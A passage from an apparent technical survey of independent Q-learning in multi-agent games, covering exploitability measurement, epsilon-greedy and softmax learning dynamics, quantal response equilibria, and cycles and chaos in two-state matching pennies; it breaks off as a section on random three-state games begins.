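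A pool of past opponents gives a broader test but can still miss weaknesses. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains simulated badminton players through self-play, compares saved versions in a matrix of win rates and notes that a policy can beat recent opponents while remaining vulnerable to an older style. Even a policy with an outstanding record can still be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program running at superhuman strength. These opponents won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

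### Computing the gap exactly

The duality gap compares each policy with its worst possible opponent instead of the opponents it happened to meet. For a small game with known rules, one can compute it without any learning:

1. Freeze agent 2's policy y and build the induced decision process from r_y and p_y.
2. Solve that process by repeated Bellman updates. The result, U(s), is the most agent 1 could earn from state s.
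3. Freeze agent 1's policy x and solve agent 2's problem in the same way. The result, L(s), is the least to which agent 2 could hold agent 1.
4. Subtract L(s) from U(s) in every state and report the largest difference.

In the earlier two-state example with γ at 0.95, agent 2 plays heads 60% of the time in A and 50% in B, and agent 1's best response is worth U(A) = 11.03 and U(B) = 10.97. If agent 1 instead tosses a fair coin in both states, agent 2 scores half the time whatever it does, so L is 10 in both states. The gap is 1.03 from A and 0.97 from B, and the figure to report is the larger, 1.03, out of a maximum of 20. Both agents still average half a point per step, as they would at equilibrium. Starting from zeros, 194 rounds of updates bring U within 0.001 of its true value, which takes a fraction of a second on a computer.

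The calculation should use the game's true rewards and probabilities, because a learned model may contain the errors that the test is meant to detect. *NashDreamer* (2026) evaluates its agents' policies in the true game, although the agents learn such a model. Many papers call the duality gap NashConv. Timbers and colleagues divide it by the number of players to get exploitability, so the cycle's gap of 1.6 becomes an exploitability of 0.8.

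The gap has to stay low to establish last-iterate convergence, since a fluctuating gap may be low only for a moment. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore plot it at fixed intervals throughout training. The gap also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

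### Training a challenger

When the game is too large or its rules are unknown, a researcher can freeze one agent and train a new one to beat it. Littman tested his learners this way in 1994. Against a frozen opponent in a small game, the convergence theorem for Q-learning applies again. Repeating the test with the other agent frozen gives an estimate of the gap.

If x̂ is the challenger trained against y, and ŷ the challenger trained against x, then

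V_{x̂,y}(s) − V_{x,ŷ}(s) ≤ max_x' V_{x',y}(s) − min_y' V_{x,y'}(s).

The right-hand side is the true gap. The inequality holds because no challenger can do better than a best response. A poorly trained challenger therefore makes the frozen policy look safer than it is.

Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in games small enough for an exact calculation. Against a random player in Leduc poker, a tabular challenger found 99.6% of the true gap, but one with a neural network found only 86%. The exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the challenger took 150 seconds, so there is little reason to train a challenger in a small game with known rules.

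Their chess experiment shows that a failed search can be misleading. The challenger beat an early version of a chess program but found no way to beat later versions, even though they were still weak. The team's explanation was that a challenger that never wins gets no signal to learn from. In Go, their challenger succeeded by steering the program toward nearly full boards, which the program misjudged, probably because it had seen such boards only at the start of its training.

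Training several challengers and keeping the best tightens the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three from different starting points and measures each over 1,000 games. However, the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, which introduces a bias in the other direction. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) has this problem because it reports a challenger's highest smoothed reward. It is safer to choose the challenger on one set of games and measure it on another.

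### Seeds, exploration and unvisited states

Two runs of the same algorithm can end differently because the random seed determines the agents' random moves. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) trained a tabular Q-learner against itself in Leduc poker with eight seeds and tested it against a near-optimal player. The average result was −0.085 per game, compared with about −0.78 for random play, but individual seeds ranged from −0.169 to +0.005. Someone who had run only the best seed would have concluded that the learner was as good as the near-optimal player.

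Comparing algorithms takes many more runs than most experiments use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, with five runs per task on a set of Atari games, more than half of comparisons would find an improvement where none existed. *Position* (2024) estimates that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. But one run that cycles forever is enough to refute a claim that an algorithm always converges.

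Averaging across seeds can also make learners appear to have converged when they have not. If four runs are each in a different round of the cycle above, their average policies are 1/2 and their average reward is 0 at every moment. One should therefore compute the gap for each run and then average the gaps. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting individual runs as well as the average.

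The final evaluation should freeze both Q-tables and report results for the greedy and exploring policies separately. In matching pennies, two epsilon-greedy agents that explore on a fraction ε of moves have a gap of 2(1−ε), unless their Q-values tie. With ε at 0.1, the gap is 1.8 for the exploring policies and 2 for the greedy ones. With ε at 1, the gap is 0 even though the agents use nothing they learned. Exploration can also make good policies look worse. In a game where each player has one action that always earns 1 more than the other, greedy agents that have learned to pick it have a gap of 0. With ε at 0.1, each still picks the worse action 5% of the time, so the exploring policies have a gap of 0.1. For algorithms whose time average is supposed to converge, the evaluation should also report results for the average policy.

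A frozen table may also contain entries that the agents rarely or never updated because their own policies seldom reached those states. These entries stay close to their initial guesses, but a different opponent might steer the game there. Yorulmaz and colleagues avoid this in their tests by choosing games in which every state has a visit probability of at least 5%, whatever independent policies the players use. In other games, visit counts for every state-action pair show which entries are based on data, and taking the largest gap over all starting states reveals errors in states the learners rarely reached.

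## What does independent Q-learning do in a game with one state?

In a game with one state, the opponent's learning can change an agent's rewards but not the next state, which is always the same. Each agent keeps one Q-value per action. Whether the two agents converge depends on how they choose actions from their Q-values. Epsilon-greedy agents can match a mixed-strategy equilibrium only in their long-run action frequencies. Softmax agents play each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. They can converge to fixed probabilities, but these usually differ from the Nash equilibrium.

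### Two epsilon-greedy learners

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, studied games with two players and two actions each. They let the step size shrink toward zero, which averages out the randomness and leaves a predictable path for the Q-values. Let π(a) be the probability that an agent plays a, and R(a) its average reward for a against the opponent's current policy. Each entry then moves at the rate

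dQ(a)/dt = π(a) [ R(a) + γ max_a' Q(a') − Q(a) ].

The factor π(a) appears because Q-learning updates only the action it has just played. *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gomes and Kowalczyk, 2009) introduced the same weighting a year earlier.

With 10% exploration, each agent plays its higher-valued action 95% of the time, and its policy stays fixed until the other action's Q-value becomes higher. The two agents have four possible combinations of higher-valued actions, and the model has a separate set of equations for each.

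In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 and no discounting, the agents pass through the regimes in a loop. Suppose both rate heads higher. The opponent, who wants the coins to differ, earns 0.05 on average from heads and would earn 0.95 from tails. Its entry for heads falls quickly because it plays heads so often, while its entry for tails rises slowly. Once the tails entry is higher, the opponent switches to tails. The matcher then earns only 0.05 from heads, so it eventually switches to tails too. The opponent returns to heads, the matcher follows, and the loop starts again.

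An epsilon-greedy agent can also play a mixture by switching between two actions whose entries are nearly tied. Suppose its discount factor is 0, both entries stand at 4, and the two actions now earn 2 and 1 on average. Whichever entry is higher gets most of the updates and falls below the other, so the greedy action keeps changing and the two entries fall together. They fall at the same speed if the agent plays the better action 60% of the time, because 0.6 × (4 − 2) = 0.4 × (4 − 1). When the entries reach 2.5, that share has risen to 75%. Wunder and colleagues call this a sliding update. It happens only when both entries are falling, because a rising greedy entry gets more updates than the other and pulls further ahead.

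### Which two-action games converge

The greedy action can keep alternating forever, so Wunder and colleagues count play as converged when the frequency of each action over a short period stays within a fixed range. Using this definition, they sorted two-action games into six classes, based on the game's equilibria and on whether some outcome gives both players a higher payoff than equilibrium does. If a game has several equilibria, the comparison uses the lowest equilibrium payoffs.

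| Equilibria | Does some outcome pay both players more? | Example | What the small-step model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with random play | No | Matching pennies | Converges to equilibrium |
| One, with random play | Yes | Spoiled Child | Never converges |
| Two deterministic, one random | No | Bach or Stravinsky | Converges to a deterministic equilibrium |
| Two deterministic, one random | Yes | Chicken | May or may not converge |
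| One, where some player has an action that is always best | No | Deadlock | Converges to equilibrium |
| One, where some player has an action that is always best | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Depends on the starting values |

Constant-sum games always fall in the "No" rows. The two payoffs add up to the same constant in every outcome, so no outcome can give both players more than they get at equilibrium. A constant-sum game with four different payoffs also can't have two deterministic equilibria, so it belongs to the same class as either matching pennies or Deadlock. The model converges to equilibrium in both classes.

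Spoiled Child shows what goes wrong in the other rows. A parent chooses whether to spoil or punish, and a child chooses whether to behave or misbehave. At equilibrium, the parent gets 2/3 and the child 1.5 on average. If the parent spoils and the child behaves, they get 1 and 2. Once both agents reach that outcome, their Q-values rise above the equilibrium level, which keeps the agents there for a while. But the child would get 3 by misbehaving. When it discovers this through exploration, it misbehaves, the parent starts to punish, and the cycle repeats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a similar cycle can leave both players better off than at equilibrium. In one simulation, the agents averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 1.

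The convergence result for constant-sum games applies only to infinitely small steps and mostly assumes that the Q-values start at their highest possible level, so that each agent tries both actions before settling down. The paper only sketches the proofs. It also assumes that all payoffs are different, which isn't true of matching pennies, the paper's own example of the class. In a simulation of matching pennies with a step size of 0.0001 and 10% exploration, the frequencies did converge to one half.

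With ordinary step sizes, the cycles may not die out. Gomes and Kowalczyk tested a game whose only equilibrium has both players choosing each action half the time. Each player gets 2.5 at equilibrium, and no outcome gives both more, so the game belongs to the convergent class. With a step size of 0.1 and 10% exploration, both their model and the individual run they show kept cycling. The median Q-values over 5,000 runs still settled, because runs at different points in the cycle cancelled out.

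### Why a greedy agent can match only frequencies

When equilibrium requires a player to mix several actions, those actions must have the same expected payoff, so their correct Q-values are equal. An epsilon-greedy agent nevertheless plays whichever has the slightly higher Q-value almost all the time. In the small-step model, the loop in matching pennies shrinks until the agents switch between heads and tails infinitely fast, so their frequencies over any short period match the equilibrium. At any single moment, however, each agent plays one side with 95% probability.

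An opponent that knew an agent's current Q-values could therefore win 95% of rounds. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the duality gap of the current policies stays at 1.8 even if the frequencies of play converge perfectly. An opponent that sees only how often the agent has played heads and tails gets no such advantage, but it might still notice that the agent plays each in long runs.

*Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (Leslie and Collins, 2005) concludes that agents who choose actions from their value estimates, including softmax agents, can't usually play a Nash equilibrium. A softmax agent with temperature T that plays heads a third of the time must have a Q-value for tails that is T ln 2 (about 0.69T) higher than its Q-value for heads. If heads and tails earn the same, the agent's correct Q-values are equal, and it plays each half the time.

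### Softmax learners in matching pennies

Softmax probabilities change smoothly with the Q-values, so a small amount of noise no longer flips the policy. Let x be the matcher's probability of heads and y the opponent's, with payoffs of 1 and −1. It is easier to work with the log-odds u = ln(x/(1−x)) and v = ln(y/(1−y)), because for a softmax agent

u = [ Q(heads) − Q(tails) ] / T.

Suppose that both of an agent's entries move toward their average targets at the same rate α in every round. The discount term adds the same amount to both targets, so it cancels from the difference between the entries. In each round, u then changes by α/T times R(heads) − R(tails) − Tu. The matcher earns 2y − 1 on average from heads and −(2y − 1) from tails, and the opponent's rewards are the reverse with x in place of y. If time t advances by α/T per round, the two agents follow

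du/dt = 2(2y − 1) − Tu

dv/dt = −2(2x − 1) − Tv.

Both rates are zero only at u = v = 0, where each player shows heads half the time. Near that point, 2(2y − 1) is approximately v and 2(2x − 1) is approximately u, so the equations become du/dt = v − Tu and dv/dt = −u − Tv. The eigenvalues of this linear system are −T ± i. The imaginary part makes play circle the equilibrium once every 2π units of time, and the real part makes the radius shrink in proportion to e^(−Tt).

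If T is 0, play circles forever. This case doesn't describe a greedy Q-learner, although a softmax agent with a very low temperature plays almost greedily. The term −Tu arises because Q-learning gradually forgets old rewards. Without it, the players add up all past rewards, as in the exponential rule that Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved cycles forever. At T = 0.1, the swing shrinks by about 47% in each cycle, to e^(−0.2π) of its previous size. With a step size of 0.001, a cycle takes about 630 rounds.

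Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, prove that this convergence doesn't require starting close to equilibrium. In the plane of u and v, the area of any region of starting points shrinks at a constant rate equal to the sum of the players' temperatures. A path that returned to its starting point would enclose a region whose area never shrank, which is impossible, so play must approach a resting point. Matching pennies has only one. The same argument rules out cycles in every two-action game if both temperatures are positive, although games with several equilibria can have several resting points.

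### Step size and temperature

Real agents learn in separate rounds, and a discrete step moves play along a straight line that leaves the circle slightly outward. If each step advances t by h, it multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the square root of (1 − hT)² + h². This is below 1 only if

h < 2T/(1 + T²).

Because h = α/T, play spirals outward unless the Q-learning step size α is below 2T²/(1 + T²), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, any step size below 1 works, but at T = 0.1 the limit is about 0.02. With a step size of 0.05 at T = 0.1, the swing grows by about 7% per round near equilibrium. The growth eventually stops because Q-values can't exceed the largest payoff, but play never settles.

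The limit also restricts how fast the agents can converge. The best step size for this game is T²/(1 + T²), which multiplies the swing by 1/√(1 + T²) each round. Halving the swing takes about 140 rounds at T = 0.1 and about 14,000 at T = 0.01. These figures leave out the noise from sampled rewards, which requires even smaller steps.

### The price of exploration

Setting du/dt and dv/dt to zero gives a pair of policies in which each is the softmax response to the other. This is the quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In matching pennies it is the same as the Nash equilibrium at every temperature, but only because the Nash equilibrium is an even mix.

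In a different game, the row player receives 3 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. The column player receives the negative of these amounts. At the Nash equilibrium each player chooses the first action a third of the time, and the value of the game is 1/3. A softmax row player would choose that mix only if its second action earned more than its first, which requires the column player to move away from its own Nash strategy. The row player's mix then changes in response. With T = 1, the two players' softmax choices are consistent with each other when the row player chooses the first action with probability 0.466 and the column player with probability 0.311. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the row player is closer to an even mix. The column player is slightly further from an even mix because its first action now loses more on average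 than its second.

The table shows how this equilibrium changes with temperature. The last two columns come from the calculation used for matching pennies, applied near this game's resting point.

| Temperature | Row player's chance of first action | Column player's chance of first action | Duality gap | Shrinkage of the swing per cycle, with tiny steps | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
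| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 99% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.046 | 38% | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.332 | 0.005 | 5% | 0.0001 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | None | None |

For comparison, the gap in this game is 1 when both players toss a fair coin. Each tenfold cut in temperature reduces the gap by a factor of 7 to 10, but at low temperatures it also reduces the largest stable step size about a hundredfold. Play close to the Nash equilibrium therefore requires very slow learning.

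With two actions each, the gap is at most 2T ln 2, or about 1.39T, and in this game it is well below that. The bound holds because a softmax response maximizes the player's expected reward plus T times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how random the policy is and can't exceed ln n for n actions, so a player can gain at most T ln n by switching to a best response. Garrido-Merchán notes that learners at a fixed temperature converge to the Nash equilibrium of a different game, whose payoffs include this entropy bonus. Temperature matters only relative to the size of the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect on the equilibrium as dividing the temperature by 10.

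### A convergence theorem for zero-sum games

The calculations for two actions extend to any number. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves that if every player's temperature is positive, the smooth equations converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium from any starting point where every action has positive probability. Players may use different temperatures, and no parameter needs tuning. The theorem also covers networks of players in which each player uses the same strategy against all its neighbors and the players' payoffs, each multiplied by a positive constant for that player, add up to zero.

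The proof tracks the distance from current play to the equilibrium, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let the equilibrium be (p, q) and current play be (x, y), and let A be the row player's payoff matrix. The payoffs change the row player's distance at the rate (x − p)·A(y − q) and the column player's at exactly the opposite rate. In the total distance D, these effects cancel. What remains is the effect of exploration, which always brings play closer:

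dD/dt = −T [ KL(p,x) + KL(x,p) + KL(q,y) + KL(y,q) ],

if both players use temperature T. The right-hand side is at most −T times D, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Tt). This explains the circles in matching pennies, since without exploration the payoffs only move play around the equilibrium.

Leonardos and colleagues found in simulations that exploration by one player was enough for play to converge in a two-player variant of matching pennies. This fits the linear equations for matching pennies, where the swing still shrinks if only one player has a positive temperature T, but half as fast as when both do. In a network of seven players where only three explored, some of the others ended up with different outcomes in different runs. They also suggest lowering the temperatures slowly while play follows the moving equilibrium, which led to the Nash equilibrium in simulations.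 With discrete steps, the step size would have to shrink at least as fast as the square of the temperature to keep play stable.

Outside zero-sum games, convergence can require much more exploration. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the same equations converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium in any game with N players if every temperature exceeds δ(N − 1), where δ is the most that one other player can change the reward for a given action by switching actions. For two players with payoffs between −1 and 1, δ can be as large as 2. Play converges at such high temperatures partly because the players respond only weakly to their rewards. At a temperature of 2, a player picks an action that earns 2 more than its only alternative just 73% of the time.

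### The equations describe a modified algorithm

The smooth equations assume that an agent updates both of its Q-values at the same rate. Plain Q-learning updates only the value of the action it plays, so a rarely played action keeps an old value for a long time. Tuyls and colleagues derived the equations for softmax Q-learning in 2003, and Kaisers and Tuyls pointed out the mismatch in 2010, as Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) recount in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. Several later papers applied the equations to independent Q-learning without mentioning the difference.

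Goll and colleagues showed how much the actual algorithm can differ from the smooth equations in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a temperature of 1, a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8, the equations converge within a few hundred rounds. Under the algorithm, play seemed to settle but began oscillating after about 70,000 rounds. From another starting point, the two agents cooperated almost all the time for about two million rounds before oscillating. The delay arises because an agent that nearly always defects rarely updates its value for cooperating, so its policy responds late to changes in its opponent. When it finally responds, the opponent's rewards shift, and the two agents swap roles.

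In this game the oscillations appeared only when the discount factor exceeded about 0.75. Discounting has no effect on the smooth equations for a one-state game because both entries receive the same discounted amount at the same rate. In plain Q-learning, the entry for the more frequently played action reflects changes in that amount sooner.

The problem doesn't arise in matching pennies near equilibrium, because both actions come up equally often. To a first approximation, plain softmax Q-learning then follows the same equations at half speed, at any discount factor. But with a constant step size, random rewards still keep a learner from settling. At temperature T = 0.1 and step size α = 0.001, each player's probability of playing heads fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Near equilibrium, the standard deviation is approximately √α/(4T), so halving the temperature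 without increasing the noise requires a quarter of the step size.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a zero-sum game, so these oscillations don't contradict the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues. But they show that a proof about the smooth equations doesn't necessarily apply to plain Q-learning.

### Individual Q-learning

Leslie and Collins changed the algorithm so that it does follow the smooth equations. Their individual Q-learning divides the step size by the probability of the action just played:

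Q(a) ← Q(a) + (α_n/π(a)) [ r − Q(a) ],

where α_n is the step size in round n. An agent that plays an action 5% of the time updates it in one round out of 20 on average, but with a step 20 times as large. The two effects cancel, so in expectation every entry moves at the rate α_n. The agent needs to know only its own action, its own reward and the probability with which it chose that action. It never sees the opponent's moves or the payoff matrix.

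For two-player zero-sum games, they proved that the policies of two such learners converge with probability 1 to what they call the Nash distribution, which for softmax players is the quantal response equilibrium. Unlike the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues, theirs covers learning in separate rounds from random rewards. It requires step sizes that satisfy Watkins and Dayan's conditions. These step sizes eventually fall below any stability limit, so the designer doesn't have to calculate one.

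Leslie (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in games*, gives the proof in full. It has three parts:

1. With shrinking step sizes, the Q-values follow a smooth path on which each entry moves toward its current average reward.
2. This path approaches the set of Q-values that some fixed mixture by the opponent could produce. In matching pennies, for example, the average rewards for heads and tails always sum to 0. If both entries start at 5, their sum starts at 10 and decays exponentially to 0.
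3. Within that set, the agents behave as if each were gradually adjusting its mixture toward a softmax response to the other's. Earlier work had proved that this process converges in zero-sum games.

The proof assumes that the Q-values stay bounded. Dividing the step size by a small probability could break this assumption. For an action with probability 0.001, a step size of 0.01 would become 10, and the Q-value would overshoot its target many times over. Leslie shows that the Q-values stay bounded if the algorithm caps the step size at 1 after the division. He treats boundedness as an assumption in the theorem because he had no trouble with it in practice.

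Leslie also let the two players learn at very different speeds, with the ratio of their step sizes going to zero. Learning still converges in zero-sum games, and also in some games where the basic version fails, including a two-player game with three actions that Shapley devised to show that fictitious play can cycle forever. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (2024) extends the method to networks of players who may see all, some or none of the others' actions. It proves that in zero-sum networks, weighted averages of the players' past actions converge to a quantal response equilibrium.

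All these guarantees concern an equilibrium at a fixed temperature, so some gap from a Nash equilibrium generally remains. They also depend on payoffs staying the same from round to round, so extending individual Q-learning to games with several states requires a further change to the algorithm.

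## What changes when the game has several states?

With several states, the value of an action also depends on the state it leads to, and the agents are still learning the value of each state. The stage game at each state therefore changes while they learn to play it.

### Stage games with moving payoffs

In state A of two-state matching pennies, agent 1 moves the game to B by playing heads and keeps it in A by playing tails. Let y be agent 2's probability of heads in A, and let v(A) and v(B) be agent 1's current estimates of what the two states are worth. By agent 1's estimates, heads earns more than tails by

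(2y − 1) + γ [ v(B) − v(A) ].

At an equilibrium of the stage game this difference is zero. If both estimates have their correct value of 10, that requires y = 1/2. Now suppose γ is 0.95. If agent 1's estimate of A rises to 11, a 10% error, the equilibrium y rises to 0.975, which is an almost deterministic policy. If the estimate of A exceeds that of B by more than about 1.05, agent 1 prefers tails whatever agent 2 does.

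The agents' policies determine the values of the states, those values determine the stage games, and the stage games in turn change the policies. Sayin and colleagues give this as the reason the many results on repeated play of a single game do not carry over to Markov games. Those results are about learners approaching the equilibrium of a fixed game, but in a Markov game the stage games change as the agents learn.

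The problem is worse in states that the agents rarely visit. Zhang points out that if agents revise their value estimates after every step, the payoffs in such a state can change many times between visits. Zhang's algorithm therefore holds the value estimates fixed until the agents have at least one new observation from every state, so that they update their policies in each state at least once before its stage game changes.

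### Value estimates that do not sum to zero

In a zero-sum game, a state's true values to the two players sum to zero, but the learners' estimates may not, because each learner keeps its own and never sees the other's. Ozdaglar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to each player's assumption that it will play a best response to the other's current strategy. The two players can't both be right unless they are at equilibrium. If each player's estimate is exactly what a best response would earn, the two estimates for a state sum to the duality gap from that state. Q-learning is optimistic in the same way, because its target uses the highest entry in the next state.

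In one small example, the players earn nothing in state S, and the game moves to C if they choose the same action and to D if they choose different ones. In C they play one round of matching pennies, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and all later payoffs are 0. Once the game reaches D, all payoffs are 0. Every state has a minimax value of 0.

Suppose both players currently show heads 90% of the time in C. The matcher could earn 0.8 there by always showing heads, and the opponent could earn 0.8 by always showing tails, so each may value C at 0.8. With γ at 0.95, both then expect to earn 0.76 in S if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise, so their interests in that stage game are identical even though the Markov game is zero-sum.

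The convergence theorems for one-state games no longer hold when the game has several states. The proof for softmax learners requires the two players' payoffs to have exactly opposite effects on the distance to equilibrium. If A and B are the players' estimated payoff matrices, these effects sum to (x − p)·(A + B)(y − q), which is guaranteed to be zero only if A + B = 0. Fictitious play has the same problem outside zero-sum games.

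Ozdaglar and colleagues show that the mismatch can correct itself if the value estimates move slowly enough for play in each stage game to settle first. Plain Q-learning does not allow this time. Let m be the largest amount by which the players' estimated payoffs fail to sum to zero. Once play has settled, their value estimates for a state sum to at most about λm, where λ can be any number slightly above 1. Discounting multiplies this sum by γ in the next payoff estimates, so the mismatch shrinks if λ is below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95 and λ = 1.02, it falls by about 3% each time the estimates are fully renewed.

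Two-state matching pennies doesn't have this problem because agent 2 can't influence the next state. Its value estimates therefore add the same amount to both of its actions and don't affect its choice. Any trouble the learners have in this game must come from the changing payoffs.

### Learners with slowly changing policies

Geng and colleagues studied this game with actor-critic learners, which keep a policy (the actor) separate from their value estimates (the critic). The critic is a local table Q(s,a), updated much as in Q-learning, except that the target uses the average value of the next state under the agent's own policy instead of the highest entry. After each step, the actor multiplies the probability of every action by

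exp( α_X [ Q(s,a) − η ln π(a|s) ] )

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The exploration strength η rewards randomness, because −ln π(a|s) is largest for the least likely actions.

The critic's step size was 0.01 and the actor's, α_X, was 10^-7. The critic therefore has time to learn what the current policies are worth before they change noticeably. In this limit, the learners follow a smooth equation for z, the list of log-ratios of action probabilities:

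dz/dt = D(z) − ηz.

Here D(z) holds the differences between the actions' true values under the current policies, and one unit of time is 1/α_X, or 10 million steps of play. In two-state matching pennies, z has four entries, one for each agent in each state. For state A, the equations are

dz₁/dt = (2y − 1) + γ [ V(B) − V(A) ] − ηz₁

dz₂/dt = (1 − 2x) − ηz₂,

where x and y are the two agents' probabilities of heads in A, and V is agent 1's value under the current policies. In B, the signs of all the terms except those with η are reversed. Apart from the scale of the payoffs, these are the equations for softmax learners in one-state matching pennies, with η as the temperature and one new term. That term, γ[V(B) − V(A)], couples the two states.

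### Why nothing attracts play without exploration

Geng and colleagues proved that if η is 0, the equation conserves a weighted volume. As a cloud of starting policies, plotted by their log-ratios, follows the equation, it may stretch in some directions and shrink in others. Its total volume stays the same if the volume at each point is weighted by det(I − γP), where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policies at that point. At γ = 0 the weight is 1 everywhere, so the equation conserves ordinary volume.

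No equilibrium in which every action has positive probability can attract the play around it. If one did, a small cloud around it would shrink toward a single point, and the cloud's volume would go to zero. The weight prevents this because it has positive upper and lower bounds. In two-state matching pennies with γ at 0.95, it lies between 0.0025 and 0.0975, so a cloud always keeps at least 1/39 of its original volume. The theorem covers any number of agents and states and any payoffs. It does allow play to drift toward deterministic policies, which are infinitely far away in log-ratios.

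### From cycles to chaos

Geng and colleagues compared simulated agents with the equation at three discount factors, setting η to 0. Agent 1 started with heads probabilities of 0.62 in state A and 0.92 in state B, and agent 2 started with 0.23 and 0.87.

At γ = 0 the agents care only about immediate rewards, so the two states don't affect each other. The policies traced a closed cycle in each state, as they do in one-state matching pennies. At γ = 0.5 the paths were more complicated, but the simulation stayed close to the equation. At γ = 0.95 the simulation followed the equation at first and then departed from it.

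At this discount factor, solutions of the equation itself drifted far apart when Geng and colleagues raised or lowered all four starting probabilities by 0.001. They measured this sensitivity with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which two almost identical paths separate. The exponent was close to zero over much of the range of γ but positive at high values, and a positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. Small errors then grow until long-run play can't be forecast, even though the equation contains no randomness.

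Exploration with η = 0.1 removed the chaos, and the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative at every discount factor. At γ = 0.95, all ten paths from randomly chosen starting policies oscillated less and less until both agents played heads half the time in both states.

The resting points of the equation are quantal response equilibria with η as the temperature. The equilibrium reached here is also the Nash equilibrium, as in one-state matching pennies.

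### How much exploration is enough?

The term −ηz makes a learner gradually forget, as temperature does in one-state games. An action's advantage from t time units ago keeps e^(−ηt) of its original weight, so at η = 0.1 it loses about 63% of that weight in 10 units, or 100 million steps for these agents.

Geng and colleagues also derived an exact condition for stability. An equilibrium attracts nearby play if η exceeds the fastest rate at which a small deviation from it would grow under the value differences D alone. Formally, η must be larger than the real part of every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of D at the equilibrium.

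This rate is easy to calculate in two-state matching pennies. Near the equilibrium, 2y − 1 is approximately z₂/2 and 1 − 2x is approximately −z₁/2. The coupling term depends on products of the two agents' deviations, so it is negligible when both are small. This leaves dz₁/dt = z₂/2 and dz₂/dt = −z₁/2, with eigenvalues ±i/2. Deviations circle the equilibrium without growing at any discount factor, so any positive η makes the equilibrium stable. At η = 0.1, deviations shrink by about 72% in each cycle, which takes about 126 million steps of play.

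The condition applies only near the equilibrium, while the chaos occurs farther away, where the states are strongly coupled. The condition doesn't guarantee that play that starts far away will ever come close enough to settle. For η = 0.1, the evidence that it does is the ten paths and the Lyapunov exponents, which Geng and colleagues computed from a single starting policy.

### What carries over to Q-learning

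A softmax Q-learner computes its action probabilities directly from its Q-table, so the same entries hold its value estimates and determine its policy. It can't learn the values first and adjust its policy much more slowly, so its value estimates may lag behind the policies they are meant to evaluate.

The conservation theorem doesn't apply to softmax Q-learning either, because its updates always include forgetting. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* derives equations for three kinds of softmax learner in the penalty-kick version of the game, with random fluctuations averaged out. The equations for Q-learning and for SARSA, a variant whose target uses the next action actually played, contain the term −T ln π(a|s), which plays the same role as Geng and colleagues' η. The actor-critic equation lacks this term.

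With T at 0.2, the Q-learning and SARSA equations usually settled at 1/2 in both states. With γ = 0.1, this took about 600 updates at a step size of 0.02, but at a step size of 0.8 they overshot and circled forever. The actor-critic learners mostly moved chaotically. In one run they became stuck in a state where agent 1 won every round, because agent 2's probability of playing the better action had reached exactly zero and the update, which multiplies that probability, could not raise it.

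A higher discount factor made Q-learning more stable in these equations but led to chaos among Geng and colleagues' learners, largely because the rewards are scaled differently. The penalty game multiplies every reward by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9 a temperature of 0.2 has the same effect as a temperature of 2 in the unscaled game, which is 20 times the exploration that Geng and colleagues used. The linear calculation above, adapted to SARSA with a step size of 0.8, gives a stability threshold of about γ = 0.51. This matches the paper's simulations, in which both Q-learning and SARSA began to converge at γ slightly above 0.5.

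These results show that Q-learning can settle in a game with several states if it explores heavily, but they are less encouraging about low temperatures. As the temperature and step size fell in proportion at γ = 0.9, the SARSA learners' path approached that of the chaotic actor-critic learners.

Q-learning also couples the states more tightly near equilibrium than an actor-critic does, because its target uses the highest Q-value in the next state. In the earlier example, agent 2 plays heads 60% of the time in A and half the time in B. If agent 1 is an actor-critic learner that currently plays heads half the time in both states, it values both at 10 and has no reason yet to change its play in B. A Q-learner that had fully learned its table would already prefer heads in B. The conclusion that any positive exploration makes the equilibrium stable therefore doesn't automatically hold for Q-learning.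 The smooth equations describe epsilon-greedy learners even less well, because their policies change in jumps.

### Random games with three states

Two-state matching pennies is a single, very symmetric game. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) simulated zero-sum games with three states, three actions per player and randomly drawn rewards. They used a discount factor of 0.8 and averaged the results over ten trials of 10 million steps each.

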